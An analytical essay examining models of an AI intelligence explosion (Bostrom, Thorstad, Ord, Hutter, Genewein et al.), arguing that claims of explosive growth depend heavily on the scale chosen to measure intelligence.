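In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean, as Thorstad explains, the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving a system. This effort is an input, whereas Yudkowsky's optimization power measures a result, in bits. Bostrom divides design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit, to get the rate at which intelligence grows. If designers supply 10 units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes 5, intelligence grows by 2 units a month.

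Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that a machine contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, and that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one unit. The resulting growth is hyperbolic. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

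We can reproduce these figures by assuming that human designers alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and that the machine starts out contributing as much effort as they do. If *I* is the machine's intelligence as a multiple of its starting level, then after *t* months

*I* = 2^(*t*/18) / (2 − 2^(*t*/18)).

Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise a system's intelligence by one unit, so whether it falls depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I* when intelligence is measured by *I*, it is constant when intelligence is measured by the logarithm of *I*. On a third scale, *I*/(1 + *I*), intelligence never goes above 1.

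| Months | Intelligence *I* | log₂ *I* | *I*/(1 + *I*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 15.5 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.91 |
| 17.97 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 18 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

In the last column, the same machine improves over the same period, but its score only rises from 0.5 to 1, at a steady exponential rate. So Bostrom's conclusion needs a reason to prefer the first scale or one like it.

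Bostrom's reason is historical. He supposes that the capacity of AI systems has doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, in line with improvements in hardware and software. Thorstad objects that the eighteenfold fall in research productivity means the effort was far from constant, and that faster hardware doesn't show that the machines became more intelligent in the same proportion.

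### What would 33 million times more intelligent mean?

Thorstad shows how implausible that proportion would be by comparing the best chips of 1972, which had 3,500 transistors, with those of 2022, which had 114 billion. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He asks anyone who believes this to explain what notion of intelligence makes it true. They would also have to explain why greater intelligence in that sense should proportionally increase the ability to design machines, and why a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans should have the enormous powers people attribute to it.

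Neither formal measure makes a 33-million-fold increase in intelligence plausible. Universal intelligence could rise by that factor only if the computers of 1972 scored below about 0.00000003. A blind searcher that makes 33 million times as many tries gains about 25 bits of optimization power, which is a large improvement but not a 33-million-fold one. The number of tries does grow by that factor, but that is just the increase in hardware speed.

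Thorstad thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than computing capacity. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance. But the survey measured performance in chess and Go with Elo ratings, which Ord points out are logarithms of playing strength. Adding 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds.

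Ord says it is unclear which description is best. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes the same general point, that growth may look exponential on one measure and linear on another. This weakens the part of Thorstad's evidence that comes from games, and anyone who relies on the other three tasks would have to defend the scales used for them. But it doesn't help his opponents, who have to defend a scale on which intelligence grew 33 million times.

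### An efficiency explosion

More recent models avoid the problem by measuring efficiency. Ord describes how researchers have adapted a model of economic growth by Charles Jones, in which new ideas come from researchers but get harder to find:

growth in *A* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 because researchers find the easiest ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, *A* grows more slowly than exponentially.

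In the AI version, *A* is the computational efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as humans. More efficient systems need less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. The number of researchers becomes *C* · *A*, where *C* is the available computing power, and the total exponent on *A* rises to 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and efficiency grows hyperbolically, even if nobody builds another computer. With invented values of 0.6 for λ and 0.4 for β, each doubling of efficiency raises its percentage growth rate by about 15 percent, while swapping the values makes each doubling lower the rate by about 13 percent.

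Efficiency is a good quantity for a growth model because it doubles when the same work takes half as much computation, however we score the work. But Ord points out that the model describes "an efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, and that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. He thinks it may still provide a lower limit on what could happen, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent.

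Efficiency, like speed, raises a machine's universal intelligence only if it changes what the machine does. A million copies working together could do more than one and might score higher, depending on how well they cooperate. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but that it isn't obvious how this scales, and he sees no clear link between how many people make a decision and how good it is. He also considers an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power implausible, even with better algorithms. The efficiency models don't contradict him, because they leave open whether the systems become more intelligent.

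### Which growth claims survive a change of scale?

Ord separates two problems with measuring intelligence. People disagree about what it is, and even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide what numbers to assign. He considers the second problem much less widely recognised, but finds that it often doesn't affect one kind of claim.

If a quantity becomes infinite at a certain time, so does its logarithm. In the table for Bostrom's model, the second and third columns differ in almost every other way, but both become infinite at 18 months. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, so does the other. But one can grow faster than exponentially when the other doesn't, as can happen with a quantity and its logarithm.

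This removes some of the earlier disputes about optimization power. The number of bits and the number of random tries are similar measures, so a singularity in one is also a singularity in the other, though the same isn't true of exponential growth. Scores from universal distributions on different reference machines are also similar, because they differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

The earlier limit on programs that rewrite themselves without outside data shows that this agreement may mean little in practice. In Solomonoff's model, speed doubles a thousand times within four years. If each doubling is one round of rewriting, the limit on the program's score after a thousand rounds is only about 17 bits above the combined length of the original program and the description of its computer. The limit keeps rising with the number of rounds, so it doesn't strictly rule out a singularity.

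Observations can't confirm a singularity in advance either. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If this pattern continues, the measure grows roughly like e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which is finite at every time, so a rising growth rate doesn't guarantee a singularity. Whether one occurs depends on growth at levels that nobody has reached yet. Measurements over a limited range can be evidence, but they can't show whether a singularity will occur without strong assumptions about the form of the growth.

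Some singularities are also harmless. Physicists found infinite values at the edge of a black hole and took decades to establish that these came from their choice of coordinates. Ord says the choice of measure can produce a similar infinity when reliability is measured by the mean time between failures. A system that fails once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000 improves tenfold each time by this measure. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, the measure becomes infinite, but the success rate has only risen from 90 percent to 100 percent.

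Researchers who tracked AI progress in 2026 relied on measures such as human task time and composite indices of benchmark results, not on either formal measure. The best-known measure based on human task time is the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which expresses the length of the tasks an AI system can complete as the time humans need for them. Ord compares it to the mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon could complete tasks of this kind at any length with perfect reliability, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. He also thinks that a growing time horizon is unlikely to shorten generation times rapidly, because it measures how long the tasks are rather than how fast the system works.

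### Can an explosion fit below an upper limit?

Hutter examined the same problem for universal intelligence fourteen years earlier. He observed that an intelligence explosion seems impossible at face value, because AIXI has the highest possible score. His example is a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play has an intelligence of 1. If the best program has an intelligence of *t* at every time *t* before 1, its score rises steadily to 1 without an explosion. If we use 1/(1 − *t*) as the measure instead, the same program's intelligence becomes infinite at time 1.

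Hutter doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany this singularity. He finds the original scale more plausible because on it, an increase of 0.001 makes a program only a tiny bit more intelligent, and a perfect program is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more. The rule that mixtures of agents get the average of their scores supports his claim about small increases. The factor of 1,000 depends on where the scale's zero is, and he gives no argument for placing it there.

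He then considers why the limit might not matter. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score might decide which survives or gains power. Humans might also be so far below AIXI that the climb toward it would look like an explosion to them. Hutter thinks humans are more likely far from the top, but he can't rule out that they are already close to it. Nobody has calculated a human score, so the formula doesn't settle the question. If a tiny difference in score can decide who controls the world, the score's growth rate is a poor measure of the danger.

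Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg and Hutter, use universal intelligence in *From AGI to ASI* to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence and finally AIXI. They argue that because of this continuum, they don't need to specify the scores at which these levels begin. They call their use of the score "not literal". A superintelligence in their sense should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

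The paper's growth figure is for "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that every year each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, investment grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in a decade, though they stress that each factor is uncertain.

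None of the three factors measures growth in intelligence. The factor for algorithms comes from studies of how much less computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, such as that of a well-known image-recognition system from 2012. Converting effective compute into capability requires knowing how much a tenfold increase in effective compute improves performance. Genewein and colleagues say that capability could grow at any rate from linear to exponential, and that recursive self-improvement could make it grow even faster. They also note that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear improvements in intelligence.

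The paper calls the score smooth with respect to computing power, given ideal algorithms, but a smooth score can rise at an increasing or a decreasing rate. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every year. The score could go from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, which means progress is slowing down, or from 0.5 to 0.52 and then to 0.58, which means it is speeding up. A smooth curve can run through either series.

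For real machines, whether the score is smooth or even continuous also depends on the reference machine. Under some universal priors, deterministic agents can score above or below a wide gap but not within it. A prior could also put 99 percent of its weight on an environment that gives a reward only for the correct answer to one long calculation. A program that runs out of time just before finishing would score at most 0.01, but with slightly more computing power it would finish and score at least 0.99. Genewein and colleagues expect progress in actual systems to be uneven across tasks, and their estimate of tenfold growth in effective compute would still hold even if the score jumped.
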